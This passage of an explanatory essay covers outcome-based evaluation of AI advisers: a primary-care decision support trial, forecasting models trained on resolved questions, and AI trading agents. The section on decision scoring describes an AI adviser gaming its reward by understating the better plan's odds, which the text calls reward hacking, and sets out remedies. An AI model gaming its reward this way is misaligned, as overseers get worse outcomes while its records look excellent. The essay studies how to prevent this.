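Penda had already given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers from late January to mid-April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from that period, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them. After the first month, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than officers without it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

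The raters often disagreed. When two physicians judged whether the same visit contained a treatment error, their agreement scored 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters did not know who had the tool, so random disagreement cannot explain why its users did better. But one physician's rating of one visit would be a very noisy reward for training an AI.

Patients reported little difference in this study too. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and only about 39 percent of patients answered.

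Korom and colleagues also found that 7.9 percent of patients given inappropriate medication later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 percent of those given only appropriate medication. They suspected that some patients were content because they got the medicine they wanted, whether or not they needed it. Satisfaction could therefore hide a mistake and distort an outcome that depends on patients coming back. A patient pleased with an unnecessary antibiotic may be less likely to return and be counted as a treatment failure.

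### How many patients an answer takes

A standard formula gives the number of patients a trial needs in each group to compare two failure rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the difference, if it is real, at 80 percent (80 percent power).

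Agweyu and colleagues planned their sample to detect a drop in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, which takes about 2,300 patients in each group by this formula. But patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so another patient of that officer adds less information than a patient of a new one. The researchers multiplied their sample by 1.5 to allow for this, added a margin for dropouts and aimed for 9,000 patients in all.

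Halving failures would be a large effect for a tool that comments on notes. Detecting a fall from 2.0 percent to 1.5 percent, also a large improvement, takes about 10,800 patients in each group, or 16,200 with the same allowance for clustering. The trial had about 4,700 in each group. If the tool prevented a quarter of failures, a trial of that size would detect the effect only about a third of the time. Detecting a fall to 1.75 percent would take about 46,000 patients in each group before any allowance for clustering, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed.

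Studies that use expert ratings need far fewer visits. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. Detecting that difference takes about 750 visits in each group, a fourteenth of the number needed to detect the fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. The number is smaller because errors are so common that a modest relative reduction produces a large absolute one.

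Deaths and hospital admissions are less open to interpretation than treatment failure, but there were only 31 in the main analysis. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided against extending the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR it would take about 139,000.

A bigger trial also takes longer. At this trial's pace, enrolling 32,400 patients would take about 40 weeks instead of 12. Even the shorter trial, which evaluated a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, wasn't published until June 2026, after OpenAI had released several stronger models. This delay is a small version of Christiano's problem with a 40-year horizon.

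### Better notes or better care

The experts may have preferred visits with the tool because the notes were better, even if the care was no better. They saw only the record, which the tool helps to write. By the end of the earlier study, notes written with the tool had a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 without it. Korom and colleagues also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 percent in the physicians' ratings. The researchers thought this might be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it, because one language model was grading notes that another had helped to shape.

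Agweyu and colleagues' results on particular decisions fit this explanation fairly well. Among feverish patients, 76 percent received antibiotics with the tool and 79 percent without it. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of adults, compared with 5.5 percent for officers without it, and were no more likely to start treating it. None of these differences was statistically significant, and some of the groups were small. The tool did change some prescribing, though. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

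*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation more directly by using judges who had met the patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, working from the records.

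The academics found errors in 63 percent of the original plans for these patients and judged that the feedback lowered that by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had treated the same patients found errors in 93 percent of the original plans and a reduction of only 4 points, which could have been due to chance. Across all the patients whose plans the physicians rated under properly randomised conditions, the reduction was about 1 point. The health workers said the feedback had helped them give better care in 95 percent of visits.

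Laboratory tests also showed little benefit from the feedback. It led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. The workers did not detect more cases of any of the three conditions.

Good writing didn't necessarily mislead the academics. They also had the treating physician's notes and the test results, and much of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics expected more benefit from the extra treatment the model recommended. They may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have had good reason to doubt that these patients would benefit. We can't tell from this study whether either explanation is right, because every patient received the treating physician's plan. The treating physicians' judgement was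 not a perfect standard, since they failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary infection.

### Quick recoveries and ignored warnings

Even if the tool did improve care, most of Penda's patients would have recovered without it. About 60 percent came with a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up by themselves. Physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in more than half of visits, but only about 2 percent of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of the errors experts identify therefore cause no harm that shows up within two weeks. A perfect tool could have prevented at most about 20 failures per 1,000 patients, and some of those were probably impossible for any clinician to prevent. This is the simplest explanation for the gap between ratings and outcomes, because it doesn't require the experts to have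 been wrong.

Officers also left much of the advice unused. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

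More encouragement might have led officers to act on more alerts. In the earlier study, officers with the tool at first left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about as often as officers who couldn't see the alerts. After Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, the rate fell to 20 percent. The trial added no such incentives. Ignored alerts can explain why the tool changed care less than it could have. But the experts judged treatment plans to be better even though officers ignored alerts, so the ignored alerts don't explain why better plans didn't measurably improve outcomes.

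Following more of the advice could also do harm if clinicians cannot tell which parts are bad. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which Penda's clinicians used an earlier version of AI Consult. In 62 percent of the visits, the clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool. The reviewers judged 115 of its responses potentially harmful. Clinicians had adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of those cases, although follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues found that health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

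### Benefits that take longer than 14 days

Some benefits would have come too late to be counted in the trial. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart, and heard a murmur she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the boy may need surgery. Without the alert, he might have recovered from his cold within days, and his case would have been recorded as a success in a phone call on day 14.

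Treating high blood pressure also brings benefits over years. But those benefits depend on officers diagnosing and treating more people, and in the trial officers with the tool did neither. Diagnoses and referrals for malnutrition in young children were also about equally common in both groups. Longer follow-up would therefore be most useful for detecting rare catches like the infant's heart defect, but these are so uncommon that the trial would need far more patients as well as more time.

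## Forecasting models trained on events that have since happened

Developers train forecasting models on questions about past events, such as last year's election, so they can check the answers straight away instead of waiting for the outcome. They show the model only material published before the question's date, then score its answer against what happened afterwards.

Training a forecasting model on events that have since happened is outcome supervision, as with the AI Clinician, but without the problem of missing counterfactual outcomes. An election has the same winner whatever a model predicts, so developers can score any forecast the model makes.

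### Learning from old news

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B this way in *Future-as-Label*. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that develops the method, so they had an interest in its success.

The training used a collection of news articles frozen at a cutoff date and yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and business that later events would settle. The model in training, called the predictor, saw only articles from before the cutoff, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. A separate model, the resolver, read later articles and decided whether the event had happened.

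The resolver had no access to the forecasts, and training never changed it, so the predictor could not improve its score by sounding confident. The resolver could still make mistakes, which Turtel and colleagues treated as noise. They discarded questions that it could not settle with high confidence. But if the resolver tends to answer "no" when it finds no report of an event, the predictor will learn to forecast whether events are reported, which can differ from whether they happen.

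The reward was the log score:

Reward = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0. A forecast of 0.9 scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't.

For each question the predictor produced four forecasts, and training favoured the reasoning behind those that scored above the average of the four. Suppose the forecasts are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. The average log score is −0.73, and training most strongly favours the reasoning behind the forecast of 0.9. If the event really had a 60 percent chance, that forecast was overconfident. But four in ten such events won't happen, and a forecast of 0.9 will score very badly on each of those. Training on thousands of questions averages out much of this luck.

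The 5,120 training questions had cutoff dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The predictor had to forecast between a few days and several weeks ahead. All the events happened after Qwen3-32B's original training data ended, so it should not have known the answers already. The test questions had cutoffs from February 2025 onwards. Turtel and colleagues generated 500 of them in the same way as the training questions and took another 293, written by people, from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

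They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

| Model | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B before training, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.226 |
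| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Before training, the model did barely better than someone who always answered 50 percent. After training, it beat a much larger model on both sets of questions. It also became better calibrated, meaning its probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. On the Metaculus questions, the average gap between probability and frequency fell from about 22 percentage points to 10.

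Some of the improvement may come from learning how often such events happen in general. If the answer to 30 percent of the questions was "yes", a forecaster who answered 30 percent every time would score 0.21 without knowing anything about the individual events. The comparison does not include such a forecaster.

Newer systems also learn to find their own evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search and forecast on several dates before each event. This let them score several forecasts, each made with different information, against one outcome. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are probably sums over several possible answers, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

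Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. During training, the model's search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. It narrowly beat four frontier models at about 5 percent of the cost. It scored 0.254 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better), a very small gap for a test of 265 questions.

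### Why an honest forecast scores best

The log score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets its best average score only by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. Reporting 0.7 earns, on average,

0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61

while reporting 0.9 earns

0.7 × log 0.9 + 0.3 × log 0.1 = −0.76

The same holds for any probability. If the true chance is q, the average score for reporting p is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q.

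Many simple rules lack this property. Suppose a forecaster who gives an event probability p earns p points if it happens and 1 − p points if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.7, the average score is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1, so the forecaster scores best by claiming certainty.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities, but doing so may not give them the best chance of ranking first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025, with either side equally likely to win the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who picks a winner and bases every answer on that guess will do very badly half the time, but has a much better chance of coming first than one who reports honest uncertainty.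 A developer who trains many models and keeps the top scorer could therefore select a model that bet on one outcome and happened to be right.

### Advice changes which forecast gets a score

Suppose an overseer has to choose between two plans and asks an AI adviser how likely each is to succeed. Plan A has a 5% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The overseer will carry out whichever plan gets the higher forecast and reward the adviser according to the log score of that forecast. She can't score the other forecast because that plan will have no outcome.

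If the adviser is honest, the overseer chooses B, and the adviser scores −0.67 on average. If it reports 0.05 for A and 0.01 for B, she chooses A, and it scores −0.20. The adviser scores higher by understating B's chances, because A is almost certain to fail and is therefore easier to predict. Nobody tests the false forecast about B. The overseer's chance of success drops from 60 percent to 5 percent, while the adviser's score in her records is excellent.

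This is a form of reward hacking, so it requires no intention to deceive.

The problem goes away if the overseer will see the relevant outcome whatever she decides. A couple who move their wedding indoors because of a forecast can still see whether it rains. For such cases, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that measures how well the recommended action would have suited the outcome that occurred, even if nobody followed the recommendation. But a company that builds one factory never finds out what a different one would have earned.

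Economists and computer scientists encountered this difficulty while designing decision markets. In an ordinary prediction market, traders earn money by moving a shared forecast closer to what happens. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed running one market for each option in a decision, choosing the option with the best forecast, and cancelling the markets for the others. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that traders in such a market may earn more by lying.

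Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. A prediction market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, but the last trader knows that solar's chance is really 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, the solar market is cancelled and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she earns a reward for her correction.

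### Three ways to keep an adviser honest

Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students who know which question it will be neglect the rest, but they have reason to prepare for all of them if any question might be marked and the less likely ones get more weight.

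Suppose the overseer follows the higher forecast 90 percent of the time and tries the other plan 10 percent of the time. An honest adviser now averages −0.67 for B and −0.20 for A, a total of −0.87. An adviser that reports 0.01 for B still averages −0.20 for A but averages −2.77 for B, a total of −2.97, so lying no longer improves its score.

Carrying out plan A a tenth of the time lowers the overseer's overall chance of success from 60 percent to 54.5 percent. She could try the other plan only 1 percent of the time, but then she would have to multiply its score by 100, and a single test of the false forecast about B could produce a reward of −460. Rewards that are usually small but occasionally very large make training unstable, much as rare, heavily weighted patients made the AI Clinician's estimates unreliable.

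Human experts only need to believe that the decision maker will score them this way. A model that learns by trial and error has to receive the scores, so the overseer must actually carry out some plans she thinks are bad. A hospital can't knowingly give a patient the worse treatment to keep an adviser honest, though it can assign treatments at random when doctors don't know which is better.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying the adviser with shares in the project so that the overseer can always follow the recommendation. A share that pays $1 if the chosen plan succeeds is worth 60 cents under plan B and 5 cents under plan A, so the adviser wants the overseer to choose B.

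To learn the chance of success as well, she can sell the shares at a rising price. Suppose the adviser can buy any fraction of a share, and the price climbs steadily from zero to $1 as it buys more. Under plan B it will stop at 0.6 of a share, when the price reaches 60 cents, and she can read its forecast from that stopping point. It will have paid 18 cents for something worth 36 cents on average, so it expects to gain 18 cents, compared with about a tenth of a cent if it recommended A.

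Paying advisers in shares reveals little else about a plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that an overseer who always follows the recommendation can reward honesty about the plan's average value but not about other details, such as how widely the results might vary. Any reward for predicting those details would again favour predictable plans. When there are several advisers, none can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, so a critic who finds a fatal flaw can't earn money by betting against the project. Advisers with nothing useful to add may still get paid.

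Giving an AI adviser shares is a form of ordinary outcome supervision. The reward comes as late as the plan's result and depends on luck just as much. Old records are less useful for training advisers than for training forecasters, because they don't include outcomes for the plans people rejected.

An adviser may also care which option is chosen for reasons unrelated to its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who has a stake in the decision and can profit by misreporting. It proposes compensating the expert when the decision goes against the expert's interests. This costs money and requires the decision maker to know those interests, which may be hard with an AI system whose goals nobody fully understands.

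### Answers that leak into the past

Training on old questions works only if the model has no access to the answers. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the common practice of limiting search results to pages from before a cutoff date. They retrieved about 100 pages for each of 393 old Metaculus questions. For 71 percent of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and for 41 percent, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo was worse, at 81 percent and 55 percent.

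One question, with a cutoff in 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned an article from 2016 with a sidebar that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Sometimes a page revealed the answer by not mentioning an event. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

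El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which the search had revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. That difference of 0.134 is almost twice the improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training on the Metaculus questions.

Turtel and colleagues avoided live search and excluded articles without clear dates, but they relied on publication times reported by publishers, who sometimes update old pages. A simple leak of later information probably doesn't explain their result, because the untrained model had the same restrictions and scored 0.247. But training could have taught the model to use leaks that it didn't use before.

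A question's inclusion in a backdated test can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues compare the forecaster to someone questioned by a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that similar reasoning could answer at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10 percent in another. Developers can prevent this by using only questions for which any possible answer could already have been confirmed.

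Writing questions from later news causes a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by writing questions only from articles published before the cutoff.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces live search with a fixed copy of public Reddit posts and lets the model read only those written before the chosen date. It compares the model's forecast with the outcome and with Polymarket's price on that date, which shows what bettors believed at the time.

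### AI forecasters against skilled humans

Tests on events that haven't happened yet can't leak answers, and AI systems now do about as well on them as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

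It happened slightly sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgment about unusual events.

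But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this in *Not So Fast*. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous critic, Dominus (2026), pointed out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions, so a system can do well by copying it. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none of them, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market price.

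Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

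De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. A year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with a company that makes one of the bots.

These contests mostly ask whether something will happen. Advice depends on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a patient is to recover if she has an operation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test. They are harder to test because, for any single decision, we can observe the outcome of only the option that was chosen.

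### Questions that take decades

Training on past events gets harder as the forecast horizon grows. Ten-year forecasts require questions from at least ten years ago whose outcomes the model hasn't already seen, but today's models were trained on text that describes the whole past decade.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models that don't know about an event with models told to ignore what they know about it, and finds that the instruction is a poor substitute for not knowing. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes such failures to the fact that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge comes from after a given date.

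A developer could train a new model using only text from before 2016, but it would have less to learn from and would know nothing about recent science or technology. Thousands of ten-year forecasts made in 2016 would also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts, because they would depend on the same pandemic, and a model could learn to expect a pandemic every decade. Short-term questions spread over many months are less likely to share one cause, though Paleka and colleagues warn that even these can overlap, since a question about who won an election also reveals who won the primaries. They add that training on questions in date order prevents such leaks but doesn't give the model practice at forecasting further ahead.

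The remaining option is to train on short questions and hope that the skill carries over to long ones. It is also uncertain whether this happens with human forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 only 38 near-term questions were ready to be scored, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them. These results give little reason to trust one group over the other about the rest of the century.

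## Investment advice: separating skill from luck

An investment adviser's results can be measured to the cent every trading day. It is also easy to estimate what a client would have earned without the adviser, because the client could have bought a fund that holds the whole market, whose returns are public. Investment advice therefore avoids two of the obstacles in the surgery example, delay and the missing comparison. Luck is still an obstacle, because it affects share prices so much that years of results may not show whether an adviser has any skill.

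### How long skill takes to show

If a portfolio gains 12 percent in a year when the market gains 10 percent, its excess return is 2 points. The information ratio is the average yearly excess return, μ, divided by its standard deviation, σ, which measures how much it varies from year to year:

IR = μ / σ

An adviser who beats the market by 2 points in an average year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the average over T years has a standard deviation of only σ/√T. Dividing the average by this gives the usual test statistic:

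t = μ / (σ/√T) = IR × √T

Researchers often take a value of 2 as evidence of skill, because an adviser without skill would exceed it only about 2 percent of the time. The statistic's expected value reaches 2 after 16 years for an adviser with a ratio of 0.5, and after 100 years for one with a ratio of 0.2. Even then, the adviser has only an even chance of exceeding 2. For an 80 percent chance, the adviser with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 31 years.

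Checking the portfolio every day doesn't shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck. The average daily excess return is 1/250 of the yearly one, but its standard deviation is about 1/16 of the yearly figure, so the ratio of average to standard deviation is about 16 times smaller. Having 250 times as many observations only offsets that smaller ratio. Daily prices are good for estimating how much a portfolio varies, but its average growth depends on its starting and ending values.

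Making more bets helps separate skill from luck if the bets are unrelated, but picks made on the same day all depend on the same market. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues at DX Research Group, a company that builds AI traders, found this when they analysed two of their own trading systems in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026). Treating every position as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, so they needed roughly six times as many positions as a simple calculation would suggest.

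Clients also tend to look for advisers with good records. Among 1,000 advisers with no skill, about 23 will have a test statistic above 2 by luck, however long the records are. When Barton and colleagues ranked their AI traders in two consecutive periods, the correlation between the rankings was 0.018, so picking the earlier winners would have worked about as well as picking at random.

### Steady gains and rare ruin

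The waiting-time formula assumes that a record shows how variable the returns really are, but some strategies break that assumption. Suppose an adviser sells insurance against a market crash. In 99 months out of 100, on average, the strategy beats the market by 1 percentage point, give or take a point. In the other month it loses 99 percent of the client's money. The average excess return is zero, because 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

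Until the crash, the adviser appears to have an information ratio of about 3.5, and the test statistic reaches 2 within four months. About 55 percent of such advisers will go five years without a crash, and 30 percent will go ten. Their clients see an excellent record with almost no bad months, and it looks even better as they wait for more evidence, until a crash ruins them.

The AI traders that Barton and colleagues studied had a milder version of this problem. On their second system, agents mostly traded pretend money at live prices and could borrow to enlarge their bets. The system closed, or liquidated, a position when losses used up the money backing it. Only 205 of 6,400 positions (3.2 percent) were liquidated, but they accounted for 74 percent of gross losses. The simulation also closed these positions later than the real exchange would have.

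An overseer could have seen the danger before any of these losses. The typical bet was five times the money behind it in both calm and wild markets, even though the wildest markets were almost six times as volatile as the calmest. Agents that users had set to chase rising or falling prices and to trade as often as possible held only about 11 percent of positions but accounted for 62 percent of the liquidations.

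Reading the agents' reasoning would have been less useful. The company instructed the agents to work out how far a price could move before liquidation. They stated the distance in 45 percent of cases but still placed bets of the same size. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8 percent ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2 percent of the others.

Bell, Haghani and White (2026), in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, tested AI models on a game that gives players the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with mentions of market moves blacked out. Players then bet on American shares and government bonds, and can borrow to do so. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, reports that Claude finished ahead of human players in 76 percent of about 200 sessions and ChatGPT in 63 percent. But the AIs'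 share bets averaged 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a 9 percent move in the wrong direction wipes out the player's capital. The American market has moved that much on only seven days since 2000, so a reckless player could go for years without facing such a move. The models could explain the standard formulas for sizing a bet, but they didn't apply them well.

### Two-week contests

Several groups have let AI models trade in live markets, where nobody can leak the answers. In the best known contest, Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gives each model $10,000. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances from the first season in 2025, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes four later contests. Jiang, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on currencies in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*

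| Test | Market | Length | Entrants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Cryptocurrencies | Just over two weeks | 6 models | 2 made money; total capital fell by about 30 percent |
| Alpha Arena, later contests | American technology shares | Two weeks each | 8 models in 4 contests | 6 of 32 results were profitable; total capital fell by about a third |
| Jiang and colleagues | Currencies | Six weeks | 10 models | From a gain of nearly 10 percent to a loss of 15.1 percent |
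| Barton and colleagues, first system | Cryptocurrency tokens | Three weeks | 3,505 accounts, one model | 16.2 percent of accounts made money |

A trader would need an information ratio of about 10, twenty times that of the good adviser above, to reach a test statistic of 2 in two weeks. The rankings are therefore close to meaningless. A DeepSeek model came second in the first Alpha Arena, and one came last in the currency test. Alibaba's Qwen came first in both, but with ten entrants, an earlier winner has a one-in-ten chance of winning again by luck. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, which announced the currency results, warns against treating six weeks as a measure of long-term ability.

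The losses are more informative than the rankings, partly because trading costs add up much faster than gains from skill. In one Alpha Arena contest, Qwen made 1,418 trades while Grok, following the same instructions, made 158. On Barton and colleagues' first system, each swap cost 2.3 percent, so swapping a whole account thirty times would use up about half of it in fees. An overseer can detect overtrading within days, but an agent that trades less isn't necessarily better at choosing what to buy.

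The 3,505 accounts on that system all used the same model to trade the same 12 tokens, and on one day 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. They therefore also amounted to far fewer than 3,505 separate tests.

### Longer tests on old prices

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices, so it can cover decades in an afternoon. Later information can leak into it in the same ways as into the backdated forecasting questions, and also through the choice of shares. Anyone who tests a strategy on today's famous companies is choosing shares already known to have done well. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, calculated that equal holdings in 56 of today's largest American companies would have gained 40.1 percent in 2020, when a fund tracking the S&P 500 index gained 17.2 percent.

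Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, checked whether published gains hold up in a fairer test. FinMem, a trading system built on a language model, had a reported gain of 62 percent on Tesla shares over six months in which the price fell by 20 percent. Li and colleagues reran the system over the same months, and it gained 20 percent with one model and 5 percent with another.

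They then built a backtest called FINSABER, which covers 2004 to 2024 and draws shares from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market. On randomly chosen shares, buying and holding returned 6.7 percent a year. A second AI system, FinAgent, returned 4.5 percent, and FinMem lost 0.1 percent. The models may have memorized data from some of these years during training, which should have helped them, but they still did worse than buying and holding.

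FinAgent looked much better on shares that had recently been rising. It earned 14 percent a year, compared with 9.9 percent for holding them. After allowing for its exposure to the market, Li and colleagues estimated that it had added 6.6 percentage points a year. But an adviser with no skill would get a result at least that far from zero about a third of the time.

Wang tested six models in 91 runs across three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rise of 2026. Wang split each agent's return into the part that came from holding the market or a common type of share, such as shares in fast-growing companies, and the rest, called alpha. In 2022, for example, all six models lost less than the market on average, but only because they kept more than half of their money in cash.

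None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence against skill because the margin of error was so wide. The standard error for a single run was about 7.2 points a year, so an agent that truly added 3.6 points would have an information ratio of about 0.5 and would need the same 16 years to show a significant alpha. The average alpha over all runs is better evidence. It was −2.3 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1, which suggests that these agents had little or no skill as a group.

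Repeating the test also showed how unreliable a single result is. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random choices, ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Wang compared every trade with the same trade in a random share from the same industry on the same day, to get more evidence from each run. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. Seven runs were in the top 5 percent and six were in the bottom 5 percent, so the agents showed no clear tendency to choose well.

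Wang tested small and mid-size models, and stronger ones might do better. Barton and colleagues gave three models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But those situations came from only seven days, so a modest advantage would have been easy to miss.

### Judging conduct instead of returns

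Courts face the same difficulty when a trustee loses money invested on someone else's behalf. Most American states have adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which requires courts to ignore what happened after the decision. *Reviewing Compliance*, the New Hampshire General Court's version of the rule, requires a court to consider the circumstances at the time of the decision and judge the trustee "by the trustee's conduct and not by the return realized", and earning less than a market index is not evidence of a breach.

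This test combines foresight evaluation with process supervision, and it deals well with rare large losses. The Act's introductory note, quoted by Stimmel Law, makes the trade-off between risk and return the trustee's central concern. A trustee who bets 12 times a widow's savings on tomorrow's share prices can therefore fail the test even if the bet pays off, whereas a court that looked only at returns could not fault the trustee until a bet lost money.

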